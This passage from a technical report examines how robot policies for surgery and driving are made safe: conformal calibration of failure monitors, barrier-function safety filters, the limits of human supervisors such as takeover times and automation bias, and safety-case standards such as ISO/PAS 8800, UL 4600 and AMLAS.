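as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm in a run and the brackets mean rounding up. If the next successful run comes from the same distribution, its highest score is equally likely to take any position among the $n+1$ scores. The chance that it exceeds the threshold is therefore at most $\alpha$.

There are only $n$ scores to choose from, so the position $k$ can't be greater than $n$. This requires $n\ge 1/\alpha-1$. A 5% limit needs at least 19 successful runs, the number Huang and colleagues used for each task, and a 1% limit needs at least 99. With 98 runs, the formula for a 1% limit gives $k=99$. There is no 99th score, so the threshold must be infinite to keep the guarantee, and the monitor never raises an alarm. Ward and colleagues calibrated on seven runs, which can't support a limit below 12.5%.

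The rounding matters with so few runs. With 19 scores, using the 18th instead of the 19th doubles the limit from 5% to 10%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits this small-sample correction from its monitor and therefore treats the monitor's false-alarm level as approximate.

The limit also holds only on average over possible sets of calibration runs. A team whose 99 runs score unusually high or low will get a different false-alarm rate. If it sets the alarm threshold at the highest of the 99 scores, there is about a 5% chance ($0.97^{99}$) that its true false-alarm rate is above 3%.

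To support a claim about new patients, the 99 runs should come from 99 different patients, because runs on the same organ are not independent. A driving company can collect 99 ordinary drives in an afternoon, but it has no drives from a city it has not yet entered.

Some teams vary the threshold during the task, because a score that is normal while a gripper closes may be abnormal while it waits. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* found that a varying threshold was more stable across two policies than a single one. In Huang and colleagues' wrist-camera monitor, varying the threshold removed the false alarms but lowered the detection rate from 95.6% to 87.5%.

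### What calibration does not guarantee

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states the conformal guarantee as a limit on the chance of a false alarm during a new successful run. The guarantee does not limit how many failures the monitor misses, because the calculation does not use failed runs. Even a monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy it. The fixed-camera monitor in the table raised no false alarms in 80 successful runs but missed 172 of 320 failures.

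In unfamiliar settings, even the limit on false alarms can fail. Xu and colleagues calibrated monitors for robots that folded a red towel or cleaned up a spill. They then crumpled the red towel and placed a spatula next to it, or gave the cleaning robot a green towel, a colour absent from its training data. Most methods did worse with thresholds from the familiar setting, and some flagged most of the successful runs, perhaps partly because these runs were slow and jerky, which made an alarm somewhat reasonable.

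Recalibrating the monitor with successful runs from the new setting helped. To do this, the invented hospital would first have to collect successful robot operations on patients with crossed arteries, which are the operations the monitor is supposed to make safer. Ward and colleagues add that worn hardware, drifting sensors and different operators can also make an old threshold invalid, so a monitor may need recalibration even if the hospital keeps treating the same kinds of patients.

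### Limiting where the robot can move

A safety filter can work without recognising that a situation is unfamiliar, as long as engineers can write down the limit it must enforce. One common method uses a control barrier function, a number $h(x)$ that depends on the robot's state $x$ and is negative only in forbidden states. The safe set is every state with $h(x)\ge 0$. For an instrument that must stay outside a sphere around an artery, $h$ can be the signed distance from the instrument's tip to the sphere's surface.

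The filter allows a movement only if

$$\dot h(x)\ge-\gamma\,h(x)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The tip can approach quickly while it is far away, but must slow down as it gets closer, and at the boundary it cannot approach at all. If the robot starts in the safe set and always satisfies this condition, $h$ never falls below zero.

When the policy proposes a movement $a_{\text{des}}$ that breaks the condition, the filter finds the closest movement that satisfies it:

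$$a_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_a\;\lVert a-a_{\text{des}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,a)\ge-\gamma\,h(x)$$

If the tip is 5 mm from the boundary and $\gamma$ is 2 per second, the tip may approach at no more than 10 mm per second. If the policy outputs a velocity of 15 mm per second towards the artery and 8 mm per second sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the artery to 10 mm per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. At 1 mm from the boundary, the filter would allow an approach of only 2 mm per second.

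To calculate $\dot h$, the filter needs a model of how commands move the robot. In *SSP*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026) learned this model from 100 demonstrations per task and tightened the condition to allow for the model's measured errors. Their filter enforces a spatial limit, which keeps the tip out of a sphere or cylinder, and a behavioural limit, which keeps the robot's position and orientation close to those in the demonstrations, where the model is most reliable.

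Hu and colleagues tested the filter in simulation on four tasks, such as picking up a needle, with each shape of forbidden zone. They ran each of the eight combinations 60 times. The table gives the lowest and highest results across these combinations for two kinds of policy.

| Policy | Runs entering the zone, no filter | Runs entering the zone, with filter | Task completed safely, no filter | Task completed safely, with filter |
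|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning guided by demonstrations | 50–98% | 0% | 0–50% | 55–100% |
| Diffusion policy | 58–100% | 0–18% | 0–42% | 12–97% |

On the da Vinci Research Kit, the reinforcement-learning policy entered the zone in all 10 trials without the filter and in none of the 10 trials with it. This is clear evidence that the filter worked, but 10 trials without a violation are compatible with a violation rate as high as 26%.

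The 18% is harder to explain, because Hu and colleagues also prove that the filter keeps the robot safe. The proof assumes that the model's errors stay within the measured bounds and that the filter can act continuously, whereas a real controller updates in steps. At least one assumption of this kind must have failed in those runs, so a mathematical guarantee still needs testing.

The filter can also stop a policy from finishing its task. Without the filter, the diffusion policy picked up the needle in 99% of runs, usually by passing through the forbidden zone. With the filter, it entered the zone in at most 5% of runs but finished safely in only 12%. One likely reason is that each correction pushes the robot off the demonstrated path, which creates another distribution shift.

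### When the boundary is in the wrong place

Hu and colleagues gave the filter the location and shape of each forbidden zone. They left finding the zones from camera images to future work, and in a patient this may be the hardest part. If the software places the surface of an artery 3 mm deeper than it really is, the instrument can go up to 3 mm into the artery while the filter keeps the calculated distance above zero and records no violation.

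Engineers can enlarge the zone, but the extra margin must exceed the perception error. The software that Chen and colleagues used to locate instruments in surgical video misplaced one instrument by 6.3 mm on average. A margin of that size around the common bile duct could also cover the place where the clip belongs.

Mislabelling a structure is worse than misjudging its distance. If the software labels a crossed artery as the duct, it may put no forbidden zone around the artery. The behavioural limit would not help, because it compares the robot's pose with the demonstrations and ignores the anatomy. The robot could therefore clip the artery from a familiar position.

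Correcting the boundary during a movement creates another problem. If a new image shows that the tip is already 3 mm inside the zone, the condition requires the tip to retreat at 6 mm per second or more. This is sensible for an empty instrument, but a grasper holding the artery would pull on the artery as it retreated.

Limiting an instrument's position also does not limit its force. Hu and colleagues' filter constrains only the tip, so the tip could stay outside every zone while the instrument tears tissue by pulling too hard or presses its shaft against an organ. Engineers could add a barrier function equal to the highest safe force minus the measured force, but they would need a reliable force measurement and a safe limit for that patient's tissue.

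### When the filter changes the policy

Engineers can use conformal calibration to decide how much model error a filter should allow for. They record the largest error in each of $n$ runs, sort these errors, and use the one at position $k$ as the margin $r$. In the earlier example, a margin of 3 mm per second would reduce the maximum permitted approach speed from 10 to 7 mm per second.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* that this calculation is circular. The margin changes how the filter moves the robot, and the model's errors can be larger for the new movements than for the runs used to calculate the margin.

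Their counterexample has a safe set of $x\ge 0$. The model predicts that a positive command moves the system away from the boundary, but it actually moves the system towards it. The calibration policy uses only one negative command, which moves the system away from the boundary, so every calibration run is safe and the measured error is finite. Based on the model, the filter then requires a positive command near the boundary, which drives the system out of the safe set. More calibration runs with the same policy would not reveal the mistake.

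Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues solve this by changing the policy in stages. At each stage, they bound how much the change could increase the model error, include that increase in the margin, and collect new runs under the updated policy. This preserves a probabilistic guarantee but requires fresh calibration at every stage. A surgical team that retrains its policy would also need to recalibrate the filter, even if the filter's code and the forbidden zones stay the same.

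### Safe distances and a second planner for cars

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that engineers at the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017, includes a limit on following distance. A car following another in the same lane must keep a gap of at least

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\frac{a\rho^2}{2}+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at up to $a$ before it responds and then brakes at $b_r$ or harder, while the front car brakes at up to $b_f$. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

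If both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with $\rho=0.5$ s, $a=2$ m/s², $b_r=4$ m/s² and $b_f=8$ m/s², the formula gives

$$12.5+0.25+84.5-39.1\approx 58\text{ m}$$

A filter could brake whenever the gap falls below this distance. The rule needs no demonstrations, so it is useful in a new city, but it depends on correct inputs. If a wet road halves both braking rates, the required gap becomes 104 m. On a dry road, if the car's sensors show a gap of 60 m when the true gap is 50 m, the filter will not intervene. If the front car then brakes as hard as the formula allows, the rear car will hit it at about 29 km/h.

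A self-driving car can use a separate, conventional planner written by engineers to check the paths its learned policy proposes. The planner predicts where other road users will go and tests each path for collisions, lane departures and traffic violations. If a path fails, the car can try the policy's next proposal or follow a path from the planner.

The second planner helps most if it detects objects independently. When both planners use the same detector, they can miss the same pedestrian, so multiplying their miss rates can underestimate how often both fail. A planner that rejects too many good paths is also dangerous, because sudden unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision.

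### Choosing the fallback

Detection is useful only if the robot then does something safer. In Thompson and colleagues' tests, a person took over for the rest of the task, while Su and colleagues' robot made a new plan. *SAFE* proposes stopping the task or letting a person take over. Huang and colleagues' monitor only raises an alarm, and they leave recovery to future work.

The right fallback depends on what the robot is doing when the detector flags an unfamiliar situation. The table lists some plausible fallbacks for surgical and driving robots.

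| Situation | Problem with freezing or stopping at once | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument in open space | Usually none | Hold still and alert the surgeon |
| Grasper pulling on tissue | The pull continues and may increase as the patient breathes | Reduce the tension slowly without letting go |
| Instrument pressing on a bleeding vessel | Holding may help, but letting go would restart the bleeding | Keep the pressure until the surgeon takes over |
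| Vessel bleeding freely | Blood loss continues and hides the anatomy | Hand over immediately and clear the view |
| Car on a city street | It may block a junction or an ambulance | Slow down and pull over |
| Car in a tunnel with no hard shoulder | Traffic may hit it from behind | Continue slowly to the exit if the sensors still work |

A car that can pull over can wait there for help, but a surgical robot may have no equivalent safe state until the surgeon has control, because the patient's condition keeps changing while the robot waits. The robot should at least avoid handing over control at an especially dangerous moment, such as when a clip is half closed around an unidentified tube, although this does not guarantee that the surgeon can respond in time.

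Fallbacks also need separate tests under the conditions that trigger them, such as low sun blinding the camera that a car needs for pulling over. For the clipping robot, a team could trigger alarms at random points during runs on ex vivo organs and measure the force on the tissue until a surgeon takes over.

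## How far a human supervisor can be relied on

When a robot stops or raises an alarm, a surgeon or driver usually has to take over. The supervisor is also the last defence against errors that trigger no alarm. Stopping such an error takes four steps.

| Step | Clip applier heading for the wrong tube | Car that has not detected a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | See that the applier is off course | See that the car is not slowing |
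| Understand | Tell a wrong target from an unusual approach to the right one | Judge whether the car will brake late or not at all |
| Decide | Wait, pause the robot or take control | Wait, brake or steer |
| Act | Stop the robot and move the instrument away | Brake until the car has slowed enough |

### How long a takeover takes

Suppose an instrument is moving at 10 mm per second towards an artery 8 mm away, and the surgeon needs one second for all four steps. The instrument reaches the artery in 0.8 seconds, before the surgeon can stop it. If the robot finishes its current chunk of movements before obeying a stop command, the instrument travels even further.

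A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 m every second and needs roughly another 14 m to brake to a stop on a road with good grip. It stops about 28 m after the first sign of trouble if the driver takes one second to start braking, and about 56 m if the driver takes three.

Measured takeover times vary widely. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review, gives an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, whose test drivers were presumably expecting trouble. For 520 takeovers from published studies, the average was 2.72 seconds, and the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. After reacting, drivers still need time to regain control of the car. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, they took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and press a takeover button, then another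 3.89 seconds to regain control. A car at 50 km/h travels 97 m in those 7.01 seconds.

Much of this research measures response time from the moment the car signals the driver to take over. A policy that is wrong without any sign of uncertainty triggers no such signal, so the driver also needs time to notice the error.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied takeovers on real roads, where drivers often intervene without a request. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. They estimate that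 about a quarter of the conflicts were still unresolved after five seconds, so a supervisor who has taken control may still be heading for a crash.

### Watching a policy that is usually right

Agler lists three risks involving the supervisor's judgement, in addition to errors that a machine carries out before anyone can interrupt. People with less to do may lose track of the state of the patient or device (loss of situational awareness). Clinicians may defer to the system even when it is wrong (automation bias). They may also distrust it and reject it when it is right. A surgeon who pulls a clip applier away halfway through a correct placement could cause an injury that the robot would not have caused.

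Attention tends to fade when nothing goes wrong for a long time. According to *Underload on the Road*, most of the decline occurs in the first 15 minutes, and it is more likely when the task demands little and the events to detect are rare. But in *Mind the road*, which tested simulated driving, neither time nor automation had a significant overall effect on how quickly drivers responded to hazards, although responses slowed slightly over time with automation and stayed fairly stable without it.

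Trust that builds over weeks may matter more, especially for a surgical step that lasts only about five minutes. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two month-long studies by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In one, 14 people drove about 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to nudge the wheel before the warnings escalated, and they looked away from the road more often around the warnings.

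The reminders are an imperfect measure of inattention, since about half came while the driver had a hand on the wheel. But the other study also found evidence of inattention. Its 29 drivers ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Volvo's assistance system than without it. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, a month with the Volvo system more than doubled drivers' likelihood of appearing disengaged.

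Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, tested how drivers respond when a reliable system fails. In two simulator studies, 45 people in total each made five 25-minute city drives, one or two days apart. The car warned drivers who looked away for more than five seconds at a time, or for a total of 10 seconds in any 30. In the first study, the system handled every situation correctly until it failed without warning. Despite the gaze monitoring throughout, Nkusi and colleagues saw enough critical responses to such failures to call the drivers' behaviour alarming.

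In the second study, the car sometimes announced that it had reached a limit and gave the driver four seconds to take over. Drivers who had experienced this watched the road more consistently and intervened better when the car failed without warning. The concern for driving policies that enter new cities is that a driver who has seen hundreds of faultless hours in one city may trust the policy just as much in another, where it has few local recordings.

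A better policy can therefore bring a smaller safety gain than its own error rate suggests. The rate of harm with a supervisor is roughly

$$R=e\,m$$

where $e$ is the rate of hazardous errors and $m$ is the share that the supervisor fails to stop. Suppose a clipping policy makes one such error in 100 operations and surgeons miss 5% of them, so that one patient in 2,000 comes to harm. An update cuts the error rate to one in 1,000, but surgeons now expect the robot to be right and miss 40%. The rate of harm is then one in 2,500. The policy has become ten times better, and patients are only 20% safer.

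The value of $m$ must also come from errors the policy actually makes. Blood that hides an artery from the robot also hides it from the surgeon, so the supervisor may be least reliable in the conditions that cause the policy to fail.

### What US investigators found about drivers

In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), analysed 956 reported Tesla crashes to see whether Autopilot kept drivers engaged. It set aside 489, for example because data were missing or another vehicle was at fault. In 211 of the other 467, the Tesla hit something ahead although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In 111 others, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse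 appeared to play a role, and blamed a "weak driver engagement system". The analysis shows that many drivers failed to intervene when they had time, but because it covers only crashes, it can't show how often drivers intervened successfully.

Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in December 2023 to improve their driver-attention warnings. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists almost 99% of them as remedied, but this figure only counts vehicles that received the remedy and doesn't measure whether it works. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a review of the recall after 20 crashes in updated cars (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Part of the remedy was optional, and drivers could easily reverse it. The next month, Fortune (2024) reported that investigators could find no difference between the attention warnings before and after the update.

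Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), also requires constant supervision, and EU member states may vote on it in December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect that its cameras' view was impaired, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. An alert that late leaves the driver no time to understand the problem or brake.

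NHTSA also told Tesla it was concerned that one function promoted FSD to drowsy drivers. In September 2026, a member of Congress cited 43 videos in asking the regulator to act on drivers who appeared to be asleep (Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, 2026). *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026), published two months later, is based on federal records. Redactions in those records limit what outsiders can learn about the drivers' part in the crashes.

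Other manufacturers have similar problems. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two fatal 2024 crashes involving Fords in hands-free mode. In the last five seconds before one of them, in San Antonio, the driver glanced at the road three times, for one second in total, while the car covered about 167 m, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Each glance reset the timer for an attention warning, so the monitoring system classed the driver as attentive. Moments earlier, the driver of a car in front had changed lanes to avoid the stationary vehicle that the Ford hit.

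### Surgeons supervising autonomous steps

There is little evidence on whether surgeons catch a robot's wrong movements. The studies summarised in *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025), a review of autonomous surgical assistants, mostly measure completion time, workload, confidence or comfort instead. In *Automating Endoscope Motion in Robotic Surgery*, seven urologists and three residents operated on ex vivo tissue with an endoscope that moved automatically. They took 33 minutes on average, compared with 34 without the automation, though the most senior surgeons were almost three minutes slower with it. These results help in judging whether surgeons would want such a system, but not whether they would take over when it makes a mistake.

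*Comparison of Reaction Response Time between Hand and Foot Controlled Devices* (Pfister, Lue and colleagues, 2014) tested how quickly 47 medical professionals at a microscope released a switch. A test like this leaves out most of the work of supervision because participants know what signal to expect and how to respond.

Surgeons have advantages over ordinary drivers because they have years of training, the autonomous step is short, and they can often pause the robot safely. But *Teach Me How to Learn* (2023) cites research in which surgical teams reported less situational awareness and a lack of tactile feedback with today's surgeon-controlled robots. A surgeon who cannot feel the robot pull may not notice that it is pulling too hard. In interviews for *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, patients expected a surgeon to be present and to intervene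 if necessary, but nobody has yet shown how reliably surgeons could do so.

A direct test would be feasible. Thirty surgeons could each supervise a robot through a long series of correct clip placements on ex vivo organs. Near the end of the series, the robot would be programmed to head for the wrong tube. Even if all 30 surgeons stopped it in time, the share of surgeons who would miss the error could still be as high as about 10% (95% upper confidence limit).

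### Why intervention counts mislead

Developers often report how far a car drives between interventions. If a policy makes $E$ hazardous errors, the supervisor stops a share $d$ of them and also takes over $u$ times without need, then

$$\text{interventions}=E\,d+u\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{errors not stopped}=E\,(1-d)$$

The table shows an invented example with the same policy, the same route and two different drivers.

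| | Attentive driver | Inattentive driver |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous errors by the policy | 10 | 10 |
| Errors the driver stops | 9 | 4 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 20 | 2 |
| Total interventions | 29 | 6 |
| Errors nobody stops | 1 | 6 |

The policy looks almost five times better with the inattentive driver when judged by interventions, but that driver lets through six times as many errors. A longer distance between interventions could mean that the policy has improved, that drivers have come to trust it, or that the route was easier.

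Many real takeovers have nothing to do with errors. Wang and Zhou kept only 6,206 of the 16,446 takeovers in their data for their main analysis. They left out the rest because the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a junction, or because the context was unclear. A takeover also doesn't always make the situation safer. In *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, Campbell (2026) describes a case in which the person took over and someone still died. The override alone does not show who or what was to blame.

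Crash rates for supervised systems also measure the driver and the policy together. Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, called the analysis behind Tesla's safety claims for FSD weak and misleading. Crash counts are also hard to compare between manufacturers. Tesla accounts for about 85% of the incidents in the US database of crashes with driver assistance, but the NTSB suspects that much of the difference is because other companies' cars do not automatically report crashes.

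Engineers can learn more from intervention data if they record why each takeover happened and simulate what the policy would have done next. They also need to review a random sample of drives without interventions to find errors the supervisor missed.

### What supervision is good for

Supervision is useful even when it is unreliable. A hospital can start with a few straightforward patients and widen the operating domain as evidence accumulates, while the surgeon stops at least some of the robot's errors. No amount of testing on removed organs would provide the same evidence about living patients.

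Takeovers also supply the demonstrations that policies most lack, because each one starts from a situation the policy got into by itself. *Teach Me How to Learn* proposes that surgeons teach a robot in this way during use, and SRT-H's planner already learns from short verbal corrections. Wang and Zhou fitted a simple model of human braking to 822 takeovers. When tested on drivers whose data it had not used, and given the actual movement of the car ahead, the model predicted the gap to that car over the next five seconds with a typical error of 1.34 m. Takeovers therefore contain usable information about how people respond, but engineers have to remove late or unnecessary ones before training, or the policy will learn to brake late too.

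### Designs that give the supervisor more time

A robot that announces its next movement helps the supervisor notice and understand an error before it happens. The clipping robot could outline its chosen tube on the surgeon's screen and wait before approaching it. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 people supervise a simulated car that overtook traffic at 50 km/h. In every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcyclist and would have hit them unless the participant intervened. Participants disliked it when the car's intentions differed from theirs and when the steering wheel resisted them. George and colleagues recommend communicating the car's intentions through the wheel, a display or sound, and making it effortless to intervene. They call their results preliminary, partly because the participants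 were all aged 23 to 36 and came from one university community.

Announcements can fail because of automation bias. A surgeon who has approved 200 correct outlines may approve a wrong one without looking closely. Requiring confirmation only before irreversible movements is probably better.

Slowing down near critical structures gives the supervisor more time to intervene. A safety filter based on a control barrier function already slows the instrument, since it limits the approach speed to $\gamma$ times the distance from the boundary. At a constant speed, the instrument therefore needs at least $1/\gamma$ seconds to reach the boundary. With $\gamma$ at 2 per second, as in the earlier example, the surgeon may have only half a second. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.5 per second guarantees two seconds, but it also limits the approach speed to 1.5 mm per second at a distance of 3 mm. These times are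 correct only if the filter has put the boundary in the right place.

Attention monitoring should add up glances over time, so a driver cannot reset it by looking up for 0.2 seconds. The system tested by Nkusi and colleagues did this, but some drivers still responded badly when the automation failed. The team recommends combining prompts based on recent gaze with warnings about the system's limits. Gaze monitoring would probably help even less at a surgical console, where the surgeon may look at the screen throughout and still not notice that the robot has chosen the wrong tube.

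## Combining the evidence in a safety case

A surgical team with good test results, a run-time monitor and a surgeon watching the robot still has to show that together these make harm rare enough. A safety case does this by dividing one claim about safety into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence.

Suppose a team trains a clipping policy on 120 demonstrations from 12 pig gallbladders. The team tests the policy once on each of 60 new ex vivo gallbladders and sees no hazardous failure. The team ignored the monitor's alarms and nobody intervened, so the policy worked alone. The team wants to claim that the robot will injure fewer than 2 in 1,000 patients.

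### From a claim to its evidence

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing safety cases. The top claim sits above its sub-claims, and each branch ends in a piece of evidence. Notes beside the claims record the context, the assumptions and the reasons for dividing the argument into those sub-claims. A claim holds only where its context holds, so the clipping team has to state the patients, instruments, camera position and speed that its claim covers.

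Evidence of this kind can make a claim more likely but can't prove it. Many safety engineers therefore also record reasons for doubt, known as defeaters, and either answer them or leave them visible. The clipping team's argument might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The policy alone rarely makes a hazardous error | 60 closed-loop trials without one | All 60 organs came from healthy young pigs |
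| The monitor stops most of these errors | Errors staged on ex vivo organs | The policy's own errors may be harder to detect |
| The surgeon stops most errors that the monitor misses | A supervision test with planted errors | The surgeons may have expected errors |
| The robot operates only on patients like those tested | Screening before the robot starts | Nobody has measured how often screening fails |

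The last row has the weakest evidence. Pig organs on a bench differ from organs in a living patient, so the team also needs evidence that the results apply to patients.

### What the standards ask for

Three of the main documents on this kind of argument concern road vehicles, but surgical teams can borrow from them. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough, such as an undamaged camera system that fails to recognise a pedestrian. Developers have to look for the conditions that trigger such failures and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from conditions they have not thought of. A few specimens are a poor basis for that argument. The clipping team has only 72 organs in total, and if a condition affects 1 patient in 100, a random sample of 72 patients has nearly an even chance of missing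 it.

*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) considers ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient for vehicles at SAE Levels 3 to 5. UL 4600 adds criteria for a safety case covering the whole vehicle. According to the scope published in GlobalSpec's *UL Standard for Safety Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), developers must consider long lists of possible problems and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They may exclude a condition from the operating domain, but must then argue that the exclusion is safe. If they exclude snow, for example, they still have to show that the car can stop when it snows unexpectedly, and that this will happen rarely enough for stopping in a traffic lane to be acceptable. A car company can get the frequency of snow from weather records. The clipping team would need to know how often bleeding starts after the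 robot has begun, but it cannot learn this from 60 bloodless organs.

UL 4600 also does not cover whether a human supervisor is effective. A developer who relies on a driver or surgeon to catch errors must find evidence elsewhere that this supervision works.

ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. According to its introduction (ISO, *Road vehicles*, 2024), AI is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed requirements, so the document focuses on principles for building a safety argument for each project. Developers must look for gaps in their data that could lead to unsafe behaviour, and prevent or compensate for them. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a process for collecting, labelling and maintaining data for driving perception.

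A worked example in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) shows how much data this can take. The software must detect a stop sign in 95% of video frames when the sign is within 80 metres. The data should include every viable combination of six conditions, such as rain, fog and damage to the sign. The listed levels of these conditions give up to 1,728 combinations, or about 74,000 across 43 classes of sign, which is more than the roughly 52,000 images in the dataset. The developers use artificial images to fill a shortage of heavy rain. A surgical team would find it much harder to create artificial demonstrations of clipping inflamed tissue, because it would also have to know how the tissue moves.

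AMLAS, a method from the University of York, applies to machine learning in any autonomous system. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) divide the work into six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to a pedestrian-braking system, counts 34 pieces of evidence from the process.

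AMLAS requires separate data for development, internal testing and final verification. If the clipping team set aside 2 of its 12 training organs for internal testing, a policy that fails on 30% of organs would still have a 49% chance of passing. The people who collect the verification data must hide it from the developers and look for realistic cases that could break the policy. These cases help find failures but not estimate how often they occur, so the team needs difficult organs in addition to the 60 ordinary ones.

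AMLAS mainly addresses supervised learning on a fixed dataset, especially for classification. Behaviour cloning is also supervised learning, but a policy's mistakes can compound in a way that a classifier's usually don't, so a team that applies AMLAS to behaviour cloning has to rely much more on closed-loop tests. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS for policies that learn by trial and error, using the example of a wheeled robot that must reach a goal without colliding with anything.

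### When safeguards miss the same error

The 60 trials without failure give a 95% upper limit of 4.9% on the policy's hazardous error rate, by the zero-failure formula. Assume that the monitor misses 10% of hazardous errors, that any alarm stops the robot in time, and that the surgeon misses 20%. The rate of harm is then at most

$$R=e\,m\,s$$

where $e$ is the limit on the policy's error rate, $m$ is the share of errors that the monitor misses, and $s$ is the share of those missed errors that the surgeon misses too.

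If the monitor and the surgeon miss errors independently, $s$ is 20% and $R$ is about 0.1%, which meets the team's target. But the surgeon may miss every error that the monitor misses, in which case $s$ is 100%, $R$ is about 0.5%, and the surgeon adds no protection beyond the monitor's. Whether the test results support the claim therefore depends on an assumption about overlap that nobody has tested.

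The monitor and surgeon are likely to miss some of the same errors because the same conditions can make an error hard for both to detect. In the next table, blood or inflammation hides the anatomy in a tenth of the policy's errors. Within each column, the monitor and surgeon miss errors independently.

| | Clear view (90% of errors) | Hidden anatomy (10% of errors) | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
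| Monitor misses | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Surgeon misses | 15% | 65% | 20% |
| Both miss | 0.75% | 36% | 4.3% |

Independence would give 2% in the bottom right cell. The actual 4.3% raises the rate of harm to 0.21%, just above the target.

Unfamiliar patients can make this much worse. If the anatomy were hidden in half of the errors at another hospital, 18% of all errors would get past both safeguards, and the rate of harm would be about 0.9%. This is higher than the figure for complete overlap because the monitor would miss 30% of errors there, instead of the 10% used to calculate that figure.

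The monitor may also fail in the same cases as the policy. Wan and colleagues point out that a score taken from a policy's own signals, such as its uncertainty, describes the policy and only indirectly reflects how well the task is going. A policy that confidently mistakes a crossed artery for the duct may therefore raise no alarm. The surgeon can make the same mistake if the robot's display highlights the wrong tube, or if months of correct alarms have taught the surgeon to rely on the monitor.

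Software that combines several outputs has the same weakness. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that is right in 80% of video frames and decides by majority over several frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be right 94% of the time. Voting does not help if a parked van hides the pedestrian in all five frames.

The team can measure how often the monitor and the surgeon miss the same errors by staging errors on ex vivo organs while the monitor runs silently and a surgeon supervises. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of errors are missed by both would take about 150 staged errors, with none missed by both. Smaller tests leave a lot of uncertainty even about the monitor alone. If the monitor's 10% miss rate came from 4 misses in 40 staged errors, the true rate could be as high as 21%, and the figure for complete overlap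 would roughly double to 1%.

These figures apply only to the tested population. If none of the 60 test organs had crossed arteries, the team would not know the policy's error rate or the miss rates of the monitor and the surgeon for patients who have them.

### Narrowing the claim

The clipping team could limit its claim to patients with ordinary anatomy, little inflammation and no active bleeding. The claim would then describe organs that the team tested, and further tests could focus on that smaller range. Narrowing the claim wouldn't improve the statistics, and if only 45 of the 60 organs meet the new description, the upper limit would rise from 4.9% to 6.4%.

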